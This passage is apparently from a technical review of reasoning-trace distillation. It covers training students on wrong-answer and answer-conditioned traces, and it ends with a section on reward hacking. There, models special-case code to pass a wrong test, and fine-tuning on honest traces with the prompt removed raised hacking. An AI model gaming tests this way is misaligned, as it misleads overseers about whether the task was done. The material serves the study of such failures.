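| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

They repeated the experiment with a second loss function, which gives less weight to tokens that are unlikely under the student model. On average across both loss functions, students trained on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of the other students and kept 94.7% of the gain over the untrained model, but Llama kept only 79% of the gain with the standard loss.

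The pattern held in several follow-up experiments, including one with Google's Gemma3-12B as the teacher and another with science questions as training data. The gap was widest when Qwen3-4B wrote the traces in thinking mode. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 46.5% after training on correct traces and 44.4% after training on wrong ones. Thinking-mode traces average about 9,000 tokens, compared with 1,300 in the main experiment, so this experiment most resembles distillation from a model like DeepSeek-R1.

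Yu and colleagues also tried adding wrong traces to a small correct set. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.4% after training on 512 correct traces, and 26.4% when they added five wrong traces for each correct one. Both students trained for 15 epochs, so the second, with six times as many traces, also took about six times as many training steps. The result shows that adding wrong traces is better than adding none when correct ones are scarce, but not that they are as good as another 2,560 correct traces. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

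The 26.4% is almost exactly what the same model reached with all 22,222 correct traces. It seems that a few thousand traces provide most of the benefit here, and that their quality can therefore make little difference.

### What a wrong trace can still teach

The researchers' explanation is that students mainly learn how to organise their reasoning, for example by breaking a problem down and working through it in order, and pick up few facts from the traces. They call this the behavioral hypothesis.

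One of their examples is the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 2008/4, or 502. In the wrong trace, the teacher rewrites the terms as (k + 1)/k but starts counting at k = 2 instead of k = 1. It then cancels the terms correctly and gets 503/2. Nearly all of the trace still shows how to solve such a problem well, so the student learns mostly the same things from it as it would from a correct trace.

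To see whether students memorise the errors, the researchers tested them on the training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of these before training, 36.4% after training on correct traces and 34.6% after training on wrong ones. If the student had simply learned the wrong answers, its accuracy should have fallen. But this test is weaker than it looks, because the teacher can give different wrong answers to the same problem, leaving no single wrong answer to memorise.

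In another experiment, Qwen3-8B-Base trained only on correct traces for 444 problems that it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. It improved about as much as it did with 3,000 random problems, so the benefit can't have come mainly from learning new answers.

The paper's detailed results may be the best support for the hypothesis. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B-Base got 16.0% of its attempts right before training, yet solved 80.4% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct traces raised these figures to 56.8% and 86.3%, and training on wrong ones raised them to 54.2% and 87.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve occasionally. Some of it could come from learning to finish a solution and put the answer where the scoring program checks for it, and the experiments don't separate this from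 better reasoning.

An earlier study, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), tested the effect of damaging traces in different ways. *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) summarizes the results: models still learned long reasoning effectively from demonstrations with incorrect answers, while shuffling or deleting steps did more damage. This fits the idea that structure matters more than content, but the pattern isn't universal. In the branching experiments, students of DeepSeek-R1 did about as well after the researchers deleted a random tenth of the steps.

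### Are the two sets comparable?

The correct and wrong traces come from the same 3,000 problems, but in different proportions. Suppose Qwen3-4B solves half of the problems in 14 of 16 attempts and the other half in 1 of 16. It would then write 22,500 correct traces and 25,500 wrong ones, close to the real totals. The easier half would account for 93% of the correct traces and 12% of the wrong ones.

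Yu and colleagues do not report matching the traces by problem or difficulty, so harder problems in the wrong-answer set could have compensated for its errors, as may have happened with the failing programs in OpenCodeReasoning. Two of their other results make this less concerning. Training on easy problems worked about as well as on random ones, and using 500 problems with 128 attempts each gave nearly the same accuracy as 16,000 problems with four attempts each. The choice of problems therefore seems to matter little in this setup, although it mattered a great deal in OpenThoughts.

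The set of wrong traces is also 16% larger. The researchers don't give trace lengths for each set, but a large difference in trace length is unlikely, because with the standard loss, students trained on wrong traces wrote answers no more than 4% longer than the other students did.

Some of the traces marked wrong must have had right answers. In tests by Huang's team, Math-Verify recognised 93% of correct answers on average. At that rate, about 1,700 of the 25,778 rejected traces (6.5%) would have had correct answers. The answers in DAPO-Math-17K are whole numbers, the easiest kind to compare, so the true share is probably lower, and false negatives can't explain much of this result.

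Researchers could easily use these traces to repeat the matched comparison that He's team ran for code, in which the passing traces had a small advantage.

### Weak teachers and invalid steps

The wrong traces in this experiment came from a competent teacher. Yu's team acknowledge that many contained good reasoning and a small slip, and that their conclusion applies best to such errors. Evidence from weaker teachers gives less support for training on wrong traces.

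In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained large students on traces from smaller teachers already trained with reinforcement learning. Each teacher wrote one trace per problem. The table shows average scores on four mathematics benchmarks and the science test GPQA.

| Student and teacher | Before training | All traces | Correct only | Wrong only |
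|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, taught by a 1.5B model | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, taught by a 7B model | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, taught by a 14B model | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

Training on wrong traces still improved every student, but only by 65% to 83% as much as training on correct ones. With one trace per problem, the correct and wrong sets have no problems in common, so differences in problem difficulty and set size could explain part of the gap.

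Comparing students trained on all traces with those trained on only correct traces is more useful. Filtering out the wrong traces removed data but still raised the average score, by 5.2 points for the smallest student and 1.1 for the largest. (The paper's text reverses one comparison, placing the 7B student trained on wrong traces ahead of the one trained on all traces.) The AMC benchmark has only 40 problems, and the researchers sampled a single answer to each. Without AMC, the two smaller students keep an advantage of 3 to 4 points, but the 32B student's advantage nearly disappears.

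The weakest teacher tested had 0.5 billion parameters and solved 32% of the problems in MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 60.2% on this benchmark before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on all of the weak teacher's traces lowered its score to 52.0%, while fine-tuning on only the correct ones raised it to 69.2%.

Yu, Wang and Wang tested the quality of the steps more directly. In their method, a strong teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GLM-5.2, writes a short solution and then explains each step in response to a separate query. They prompt the teacher to derive the step afresh and correct the original solution if necessary. They fine-tuned four students on the resulting traces with correct answers, and then on two mixtures that added traces with wrong answers.

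On GSM8K, adding wrong-answer traces with many valid steps raised every student's accuracy, by 0.6 to 1.5 points, while adding traces with few valid steps lowered it for every student. The gains are small and could come partly from having more data, but extra data alone can't explain them, because both mixtures added traces and only one helped. If this holds up elsewhere, a developer would do better to sort rejected traces by the quality of their steps than to keep or discard them all.

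### Facts, medicine and larger models

A student can often recompute a mathematical step that the teacher got wrong, but it can't recompute the date of a treaty or the side effects of a drug. The value of wrong traces might therefore depend on how much a subject relies on recalled facts.

The best evidence comes from *Learning from Mistakes* by Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026). They had Qwen3-8B write traces for mathematics problems and for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. For each source, they trained students with 3 to 32 billion parameters on equal numbers of correct and wrong traces.

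When the training questions came from MMLU, the four Qwen students learned more from correct traces than from wrong ones. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, the advantage was 4.0 points for the 3B student, 7.4 for the 7B, 9.2 for the 14B and 10.2 for the 32B. So correctness mattered more for larger students, at least in the Qwen series. For the Llama student, the difference was under one point.

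The results were very different when the training problems were mathematical. Correct and wrong traces produced similar mathematics scores in most cases, but students trained on wrong traces did far better on other subjects, scoring about 12 points higher on average across MMLU, MMLU-Pro and a set of reasoning puzzles. Tian and colleagues explain this gap by arguing that correct solutions resemble one another and encourage overfitting, while wrong ones contain many kinds of error and keep the student exploring.

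Their own data suggest a problem with this account. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the error in each wrong trace, and one category covered evaluation faults, meaning a wrong reference answer or a correct answer that the program had failed to read. Gemini put 71% of the "wrong" mathematics traces (2,599 of 3,660) in this category, compared with 23% for MMLU. Nobody appears to have checked these labels by hand, but if they are even roughly right, most of the "wrong" mathematics traces were correct, while most of the MMLU errors were real. Errors did noticeable harm only in the MMLU training set.

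Answer format is one possible explanation for the 12-point lead. Before training, Llama scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would get about 10%, so it evidently wasn't giving answers that the scoring program could read. A student trained only on neatly formatted mathematical answers might also have trouble answering multiple-choice questions with a letter. Qwen2.5-32B scored 54.3% on MMLU-Pro after training on correct mathematics traces and 73.5% after training on wrong ones. It is unlikely to have learned that much about law or biology from mathematical mistakes. Overfitting may also contribute, since the students trained for 20 epochs, many more than usual.

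The medical results are inconclusive. On HeadQA, a set of healthcare questions, students trained on correct MMLU traces and students trained on wrong ones differed by at most 2.1 points, and neither group was consistently better. HeadQA scores only the final answer, so it would not detect factual errors in the reasoning like those in the medical audit described earlier.

None of these experiments used a student larger than 32 billion parameters. The Stepwise-Querying teachers were strong, but the reported comparison with other wrong traces covers only grade-school arithmetic. The case for training on wrong answers is therefore fairly good for small students learning mathematics from competent teachers, but poor for subjects where the student has to accept the teacher's claims on trust.

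### Using wrong traces without imitating them

The students described so far were trained to imitate wrong traces as if they were correct. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a two-stage method, Reinforcement Distillation (REDI), that uses wrong traces as examples of what not to write.

The first is ordinary SFT on correct traces. In the second, the student trains on pairs of traces for the same problem x, a correct one y₊ and a wrong one y₋, with the loss

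L = −log P(y₊ | x) / |y₊| + α · log P(y₋ | x) / |y₋|

where |y| is a trace's length in tokens and α is between 0 and 1. Lowering the first term makes the correct trace more likely, and lowering the second makes the wrong one less likely. Dividing by length stops long traces from dominating. If α is 0, the wrong trace has no effect.

The choice of α matters because much of the text in a wrong trace is good. Suppose a correct trace and a wrong one, each 1,000 tokens long, are identical for the first 900 tokens and then diverge. If α is 1, the two terms cancel over the shared opening, and the student learns only from the last 100 tokens. If α is 0.8, the opening keeps a fifth of its usual weight, so the student still learns a little from it. Real pairs are rarely identical for that long, but they often contain similar steps, and lowering the probability of a step in the wrong trace can also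 lower the probability of the similar step in the correct one.

In the experiments, the probabilities of both correct and wrong traces collapsed when α was 1 and the learning rate was high, and accuracy also fell. Training remained stable at the same learning rate when α was 0.8.

Xu and colleagues used 78,000 correct traces for the first stage and 53,000 pairs for the second, all from the unfiltered OpenR1 traces. After five epochs of SFT, a 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 45.8% on five benchmarks, and REDI raised this to 49.5%. DeepSeek's own student of that size, trained on about 800,000 examples, averaged 48.6%. More SFT probably would not have produced the same gain, because accuracy on MATH-500 had levelled off after about five epochs.

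REDI also did slightly better than DPO, a standard method for training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Starting from a student with three epochs of SFT, DPO reached 47.2% and REDI 48.3%. Most of the improvement came from using the wrong traces at all rather than from the particular formula.

Students can improve both by imitating wrong traces and by learning to avoid them, depending on what they already know. An untrained model can learn a lot from the general form of a solution, which wrong traces also contain. After SFT on correct traces, the model already knows that form, so the main new thing in a wrong trace is the mistake.

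Tian and colleagues' method, GLOW, trains on all traces without checking whether their answers are correct. It gives more weight to examples whose loss has fallen little since the previous epoch. Early in training, up to 80% of the most heavily weighted examples were wrong traces. Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics with GLOW had an average mathematics score of 55.2%, compared with 52.7% after ordinary training on the same mix of right and wrong traces. Most of those "wrong" traces may have been correct, so it is unclear how well GLOW would work on a set full of real errors.

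False negatives are a bigger problem for REDI than for ordinary filtering, because REDI trains the student not to write the rejected traces. Xu and colleagues counted a trace as correct only if both Math-Verify and the Llama judge accepted it, and counted the rest as wrong. This rule is sensible for choosing traces to imitate but too loose for choosing traces to avoid, because the rejected traces then include every correct answer that only one checker recognised. A developer using REDI should train against a trace only if both checkers reject it, and leave out traces on which they disagree.

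## Traces written with the answer in view

Rejection sampling loses every problem that the teacher never solves, and extra attempts don't always help. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, report that Qwen3-32B failed all 64 attempts at about 13% of the hard problems in AIME 2025.

A common remedy, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced with STaR, is to show the teacher the reference answer and ask for reasoning that reaches it. This produces an answer-conditioned trace. An answer-blind trace is one the teacher writes after seeing only the problem.

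Recent pipelines still show the teacher the answer. *PhysFieldBench* (2026) describes adding answer-conditioned traces because the teacher's accuracy was too low to supply enough correct ones. *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026) gives the teacher a larger budget for unsolved questions, then gives it the answer if that fails. In *SkillFactory* (2025), the prompt forbids mentioning the hint and suggests writing "this does not feel right... maybe I should try again" before reasoning toward the hinted answer. A filter removes responses that contain the word "hint", but the staged doubts stay in the training data.

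Comparing final answers is almost useless for these traces because the teacher can copy the answer from its prompt. A trace will usually pass even if its reasoning is wrong.

### One change to the prompt

In July 2026, Jungseob Lee and colleagues measured the harm from training on such traces in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. Qwen3-8B wrote two traces per problem under each of two prompts. One prompt contained only the problem, and the other added the reference answer and asked for a trace that arrives at it. For each prompt, they kept the first trace with a correct answer, and they used only the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced one. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each prompt's traces, with identical settings.

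The code results come from a separate pair of students, trained on 379 Python problems. For these problems, the model was given a reference solution instead of an answer, and every program in both sets passed its tests. All scores are averages over three training runs.

| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
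| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 68.3% | 58.8% | 9.5 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 72.8% | 63.6% | 9.2 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8% | 54.0% | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6% | 40.2% | −2.6 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before training, so the answer-conditioned traces damaged an ability it already had, while the answer-blind ones left its score at about that level. The damage took only about 20 training steps (935 traces in batches of 48). Accuracy fell by about 20 points on the two hardest levels of MATH-500 and did not fall on the easiest.

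Lee and colleagues attribute the multiple-choice results to the task, which requires selecting an option rather than deriving an answer. That may be right, but the students in this test had trained on mathematics, so the result shows only that the damage didn't spread to multiple-choice questions. Answer-conditioned traces written for such questions could still be harmful. The untrained model's score of 54.9% on MMLU is also surprisingly low for a model that solves 95% of MATH-500, which makes it risky to draw conclusions from this part of the evaluation.

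### Stating the answer early

Suppose the problem is to count the divisors of 360. A teacher that hasn't been given the answer factorises 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, multiplies 4 × 3 × 2 and gets 24. A teacher that has been given the answer might start its trace with "this should come to 24" and then look for a product that does. A student that learns this habit will also start with a number, but it will be guessing because it doesn't have the answer at test time.

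To measure the habit, let pos(c) be the point in trace c where the reference answer first appears, as a fraction of the length of the reasoning. The answer-first rate of a set C of traces is

AFR(C) = (1/|C|) Σ 1[pos(c) < 0.2]

which is the share of traces that state the answer in their first fifth. It was 26.6% for the answer-blind set and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned set. The answer-blind rate is well above zero, probably because the model sometimes solves a problem quickly and then checks it, and because a short answer such as 2 can appear early by accident.

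An answer-blind trace is a sample from P(trace | problem). The student must also generate its trace from the problem alone, because it won't have the answer at test time. An answer-conditioned trace is a sample from P(trace | problem, answer), and SFT on it raises the probability of sentences that made sense only because the answer was in the teacher's prompt.

There is a respectable argument that conditioning should help. *RAVR* (2025) sets it out for reinforcement learning. Write s(z) for the probability that reasoning z leads the model to the right answer a, and q for the problem. Bayes' rule gives

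P(z | q, a) = P(z | q) · s(z) / E[s]

where E[s] is the average of s over the model's own traces. If a tenth of the traces use a method that works 90% of the time and the rest use one that works 10% of the time, E[s] is 0.18. Conditioning on the right answer raises the good method's share from 10% to 50%.

The mathematics is correct, but rejection sampling already draws from this distribution, since it keeps the answer-blind traces that reached the answer a. Sampling with the answer in the prompt draws from a different distribution. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tested how different it can be by putting a random wrong answer in the teacher's prompt and counting how often the teacher arrived at it. Teachers given an answer reached that wrong answer four to five times as often as teachers guided by a trained prompt without one.

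Lee's team also found the habit in the students. On MATH-500, where neither student was shown the answer, the one trained on answer-conditioned traces stated its own final answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, against 36.5% for the other. It also failed more often to give a readable answer within 32,768 tokens, on 7.4% of problems against 0.4%. On problems that both students finished, it was still 9.5 points less accurate.

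The student trained on traces written with the answer in view produced traces about 29% longer than the other student's, even though its training traces had been shorter. A teacher that already knows the final number can stop reasoning when it reaches it, but the student didn't have the number to tell it when to stop.

Length doesn't explain the loss, however. The researchers cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, and another student trained on the shortened traces scored 95.0%.

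They also split the answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer in the first fifth of the trace and 497 that stated it later or never. Because the problems in the two groups might differ, they trained two more students on the answer-blind traces for the same two groups of problems.

| Problems | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stated early | 94.0% | 64.2% | 29.8 |
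| Answer stated later or never | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 |

These figures are from one training run, in which the early group lost 21.2 points more than the late group. The difference averaged 16.9 points over three runs.

The researchers removed the line that first stated the answer, typically about 1.4% of the text, from each of the 438 early traces. The student's score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%. The paper presents the early answer as a symptom of backward reasoning, but the statement itself seems to cause most of the harm, because the score rose even though the rest of that reasoning was still in the traces.

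### Four instructions

The original prompt included the answer and an instruction to write reasoning that reaches it. To separate the two, Lee's team kept the answer visible and changed the instruction.

| Instruction | MATH-500 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Derive from scratch and give the answer only at the end | 90.7% | 4.3 |
| Neutral ("final-check") | 93.7% | 1.3 |
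| Neutral ("out-of-band") | 94.3% | 0.7 |

The request causes most of the damage, while seeing the answer alone causes very little. The derive-first instruction lowered the answer-first rate to 36.0% and recovered nearly three quarters of the loss (the paper's figure is two-thirds).

This is less useful than it looks because Qwen3-8B had already solved all 935 problems without help, in at most two attempts, so it could follow an instruction to derive the answer. Pipelines show the teacher the answer when it can't solve the problem, and telling it to derive the answer doesn't enable it to do so.

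*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) reports an audit in which Qwen3 models were given full worked solutions to problems they had failed in all 12 attempts. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these problems rose from 0% to 58.6%. But across the models, only 45.7% of the confirmed improvements were self-contained derivations, and a third closely reproduced the supplied solution.

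A neutral instruction may also fail when the hint is very detailed. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B a complete earlier solution, including its reasoning, and told it only to solve the question correctly. On 100 problems, its responses shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and words such as "wait" and "perhaps" fell from 183 per response to 9. Both figures stayed close to normal when the hint included only the short written solution, without the earlier reasoning.

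Kim and colleagues then trained the same model on 800 correct traces of each kind. The unguided traces left its MATH-500 score at 90.9%, while those written with the complete solution in view lowered it to 65.5%. They attribute the drop to missing expressions of uncertainty, which help a model notice that it is on the wrong path. However, the traces in the two sets differed sixfold in length, and they did not train a student on length-matched traces, so the cause is less certain than in Lee's experiment.

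### Other models, and the limits of the experiment

Lee's team repeated the main comparison with seven more reasoning models, each trained on its own traces. The drop in MATH-500 score ranged from 1.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 29.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. Models whose answer-first rate rose more when they could see the answer tended to have larger drops (a correlation of 0.96, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.99). For NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron-8B, the team predicted a drop of 17.4 points before training and observed 17.6.

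Before training anything, a developer can compare a teacher's answer-first rate on a small sample when the teacher is shown the answer and when it isn't. The researchers excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, however, because both of its students collapsed.

Answer-conditioned traces also harmed other students. Traces from Nemotron lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.8 points, and those from GLM-Z1-9B lowered it by 10.2. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B as the student, the average drop was 6.9 points, but the drops in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0.

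All of these students were already reasoning models, and most scored above 90% on MATH-500 before training. Training such a model on a few hundred traces can lower its performance much more than it can raise it. Ordinary distillation starts with a weaker student and far more data.

The nearest case in the paper is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which scored 79.6% before fine-tuning, 82.4% after fine-tuning on answer-conditioned traces, and 89.7% after fine-tuning on answer-blind ones. Even this case is doubtful, because Kim's team measured the same model at 92.2% before fine-tuning. Some of the improvement may have come from the model finishing more answers in a form the scoring program could read.

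The comparison closest to real practice showed the model the answer only for problems it had failed. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% when trained only on traces it wrote without seeing the answer, and 91.2% when the training set also included traces it wrote with the answer in view, which made up 45.8% of the combined set. Adding such traces lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score by 1.5 points. These losses are much smaller than 16.2 points, but they occurred even though the added traces covered new problems.

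### HEAL: hints with a filter

HEAL, which Zhang's team at China Unicom published in March 2026, uses hints in two ways. Qwen3-32B first attempts 919 old AIME problems 30 times each. If fewer than half of the attempts at a problem succeed, the model makes 30 more attempts at it with the answer in its prompt.

If at most one of the original attempts succeeded, HEAL also repairs failed traces. It finds the sharpest rise in the teacher's uncertainty about the next token within the first third of a failed trace, cuts the trace just before that point, and has the teacher continue with the answer in view. The teacher therefore wrote the opening of a repaired trace without seeing the answer.

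A filter then looks for steps that arrive at the answer suspiciously fast. For each step sₜ it computes

Rₜ = PPL(sₜ) / (NLL(a | s₁, …, sₜ) + 0.01)

PPL is the step's perplexity, which is higher when the teacher assigns the step a lower probability. NLL is the negative logarithm of the probability that the teacher assigns to the reference answer, a, after that step. The ratio is 52 for an unexpected step (perplexity 6) after which the answer has a probability of 0.9, and 0.5 for a routine step (perplexity 1.5) after which the answer has a probability of 0.05. The filter ignores the last two steps of each trace, scores the trace by its highest remaining ratio, and discards the highest-scoring fifth of traces.

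This should also catch many traces that state the answer early. Once the answer is in the text, the teacher assigns it a probability close to 1, so the denominator is tiny and every later step gets a high ratio. A trace written without seeing the answer would get equally high ratios if it found the answer quickly and then checked it at length.

To test the filter, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read 30 traces from each source and count those with invalid reasoning or an obvious shortcut to the answer.

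| Source | Problematic traces out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Answer-blind | 1 |
| Answer in the prompt, before filtering | 5 |
| Answer in the prompt, after filtering | 2 |
| Repaired, before filtering | 8 |
| Repaired, after filtering | 3 |
| Discarded by the filter | 17 |

With 30 traces per row, the improvements from 5 to 2 and from 8 to 3 could be due to chance. The 17 faulty traces among the 30 discarded ones are much stronger evidence that the filter finds bad traces, though the other 13 were acceptable. The audit checked for faulty logic, so a sound trace that states the answer too early could pass it.

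The final dataset had 5,777 answer-blind traces and 3,652 written with hints. Training proceeded in stages and used the repaired traces last. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the last column is the average of five benchmarks.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 20.0% | 40.6% |
| Rejection sampling, 30 attempts | 32.9% | 29.8% | 49.3% |
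| Rejection sampling, as many attempts as HEAL | 34.2% | 34.8% | 51.1% |
| HEAL without the filter | 42.1% | 36.5% | 54.2% |
| HEAL | 54.0% | 40.4% | 58.9% |

Because the number of attempts was equal, this is a fair test of how to use a fixed number of samples. Filtering added almost 5 points to the mean, but removing the staged training or the repairs lowered it by nearly as much, so the filter is only part of the reason HEAL works.

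HEAL doesn't contradict Lee's main result. Lee's team compared two traces for a problem the model could solve with or without seeing the answer, and the trace written without seeing it was better. For the hardest problems in HEAL, the only available trace was often one written with a hint.

The results for rescued problems are harder to reconcile, since HEAL's student improved even without the filter and Lee's got worse. The most likely reason is the difference between the students. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solved a fifth of the AIME problems and could gain a lot from hard examples, while Qwen3-8B already reasoned well, so training was more likely to harm it than help. HEAL's repairs also keep an opening written without seeing the answer, which Lee's rescued traces lacked. HEAL is thus evidence of a partial repair for weaker students, but nobody has tried it on a student as strong as Lee's.

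### Inverse reasoning models

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) changes which model generates the traces instead of filtering them more strictly. Korman starts with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, after reinforcement learning has stopped improving it. He trains a copy, called the inverse model, to reproduce the original's correct traces given the problem and the answer.

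Because the original model wrote those traces without seeing the answer, the inverse model learns to write as if it hadn't seen the answer either. In effect, it approximates the distribution in Bayes' rule, which simply giving a model the answer as a hint does not. Ordinary training wasn't enough, because the answer is so short compared with the trace that the inverse model tended to ignore it. Korman added a loss term that lowers the probability of traces with wrong answers relative to traces with correct ones.

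The inverse model writes one trace per problem. The original model then reads the problem and the trace, but not the reference answer, and Korman keeps the trace only if the original model answers correctly. This check is weak by itself because a trace that simply states the answer would pass, as Korman acknowledges.

In one example from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the task was to make 244 from 75, 7, 7 and 4. The original model failed all 32 attempts. The inverse model's trace divides 244 by 4 to get 61, then finds that 75 − 14 is 61 and that 14 is 7 + 7. The answer guided the choice of 4, but a solver who sees only the target could try the same division. After training, the original model solved the puzzle this way without help.

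On new Countdown problems that the original model solved at most a quarter of the time, training on inverse traces raised its accuracy from 8% to 19%. Rejection sampling raised it to 13%, and further reinforcement learning raised it to 23%. With 32 attempts per problem, the model trained on inverse traces solved 85% of these problems at least once, compared with 75% for rejection sampling and 79% for further reinforcement learning.

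A Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression, so it reveals most of the solution. In GSM8K, where the answer is a single number, the benefit nearly disappeared. Accuracy on hard problems rose from 7% to 15%, barely more than the 13% from rejection sampling, while accuracy on all problems fell from 82% to 76%. Mixing in an equal share of answer-blind traces limited that fall to 2 points. These results fit fairly well with Lee's finding that answer-conditioned traces helped with problems the model rarely solved and hurt on those it could already solve.

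### Keeping the answer from the writer

Another option is to give the reference solution to a model other than the one writing the traces. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking writes the traces without seeing the solution, while Gemini 2.5 Pro has the solution and acts as a tutor. When Qwen stalls, Gemini cuts the trace back to its last useful paragraph and inserts a hint in Qwen's style. The hints start with the next goal and become more explicit if Qwen stays stuck, up to working out a single step.

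A 4-billion-parameter student trained on these traces solved 64.4% of AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. Students trained on the writer's unaided traces solved 60.6%, or 59.9% when only correct traces were used. The gain depended on cleaning the data, since a student trained before Mahdavi and colleagues removed 121 defective traces scored 61.5%. Some of the gain may also come from Gemini's knowledge. They did not train a student on traces whose writer had seen the solution directly, which would show whether hiding the answer from the writer helps enough to justify using a tutor.

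## Reward hacking learned from solutions that do not hack

Answer-conditioned traces lower a student's accuracy, which a benchmark can detect. A prompt that only the teacher sees can also change the student's behavior, even when every solution in the training set is correct. The clearest example involves reward hacking in code.

Suppose a problem asks for a function that returns the smallest of three integers, and one of its tests wrongly gives 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. An honest program returns 0 and fails. Another program could check for exactly those three inputs, return 20, and compute the minimum in all other cases. This is called special-casing. It is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task that the score is supposed to measure. (Some researchers use the term only for exploiting a reward during training, but the broader sense is now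 common.)

Running the tests gives the wrong result here, because the hack passes and the legitimate program fails. To filter out hacks, a developer needs a person or a model to read the code.

### An instruction deleted before training

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini problems of this kind with the tests included in the prompt, one of which was wrong. In the system prompt, they told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and that it would get no reward otherwise. A judge model classified 28% of the solutions as hacks.

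The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, discarded the hacks, and picked one of the remaining solutions at random. This left 146 traces, each ending in a program that does not hack. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these traces in two ways. Standard training kept the system prompt in the training examples, while what they call re-contextualization removed the prompt and left the traces unchanged.

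On held-out problems from the same set, standard training reduced hacking, as expected when a model trains on its own honest solutions. Re-contextualized training raised hacking significantly above the level before training, even though the training data contained no hacks.

They also trained models only on solutions that did hack. These solutions produced the most hacking of any run when the system prompt was deleted. When the prompt was kept, the hacking solutions produced only slightly more hacking than the honest solutions did with the prompt deleted.

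### What the honest traces contained

A second analysis covered the reasoning that came before the programs. Half of the traces mentioned a test case, 32% included an explicit intention to pass the tests, and 20% included a remark that one of the tests was wrong. Azarbal and colleagues read ten randomly chosen traces and considered two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

In one of the suspicious traces, the task was to find the smallest of three integers. The model noticed the wrong test and wrote that it could "build a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations", but would start with the correct logic. Its program was a single call to Python's built-in minimum function. In the other trace, the task was to find the largest of three integers. The model planned to return the first argument in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but the program it wrote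 did not do this.

Checking the final program can't distinguish traces that reason about getting around the tests from traces that don't, because the programs are the same. Better tests wouldn't help, and neither would a perfect judge that read only the code. But the student also trains on the reasoning, so it learns to think about getting around the tests on problems where nobody has asked it to.

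### Why hacking can rise

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Let m be the share of traces that discuss getting around the tests, g the chance that such a trace ends in a hack, and b the chance that any other trace does. The hacking rate is then

H = m·g + (1 − m)·b

Suppose that with the system prompt, m is 0.5, g is 0.5 and b is 0.06. Then H is 28%, the rate in the experiment. Out of 100 traces, the filter keeps 25 that discuss getting around the tests and 47 that don't, so about 35% of the traces in the training set discuss it.

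Suppose that without the system prompt, the untrained model discusses getting around the tests in only 10% of its traces, which gives a hacking rate of 10.4%. If training raises that share, m, to 35% and changes nothing else, the hacking rate doubles to 21%. Training should also lower g, because many of the training traces discuss a hack but end in an honest solution. But g would have to fall from 0.5 to below 0.19 to offset the increase in m.

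The calculation also predicts that a model that already hacks often will hack less after training on the same data. If 80% of its traces discuss getting around the tests, its hacking rate would fall from 41% to 21%.

This fits the results of training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest traces. Re-contextualized training raised hacking in GPT-4o and lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which both started with high rates. Every model hacked more after re-contextualized training than after standard training on the same traces. A developer who only compared GPT-4.1 before and after re-contextualized training would conclude that the data had made it safer, and would miss that keeping the system prompt would have made it safer still.

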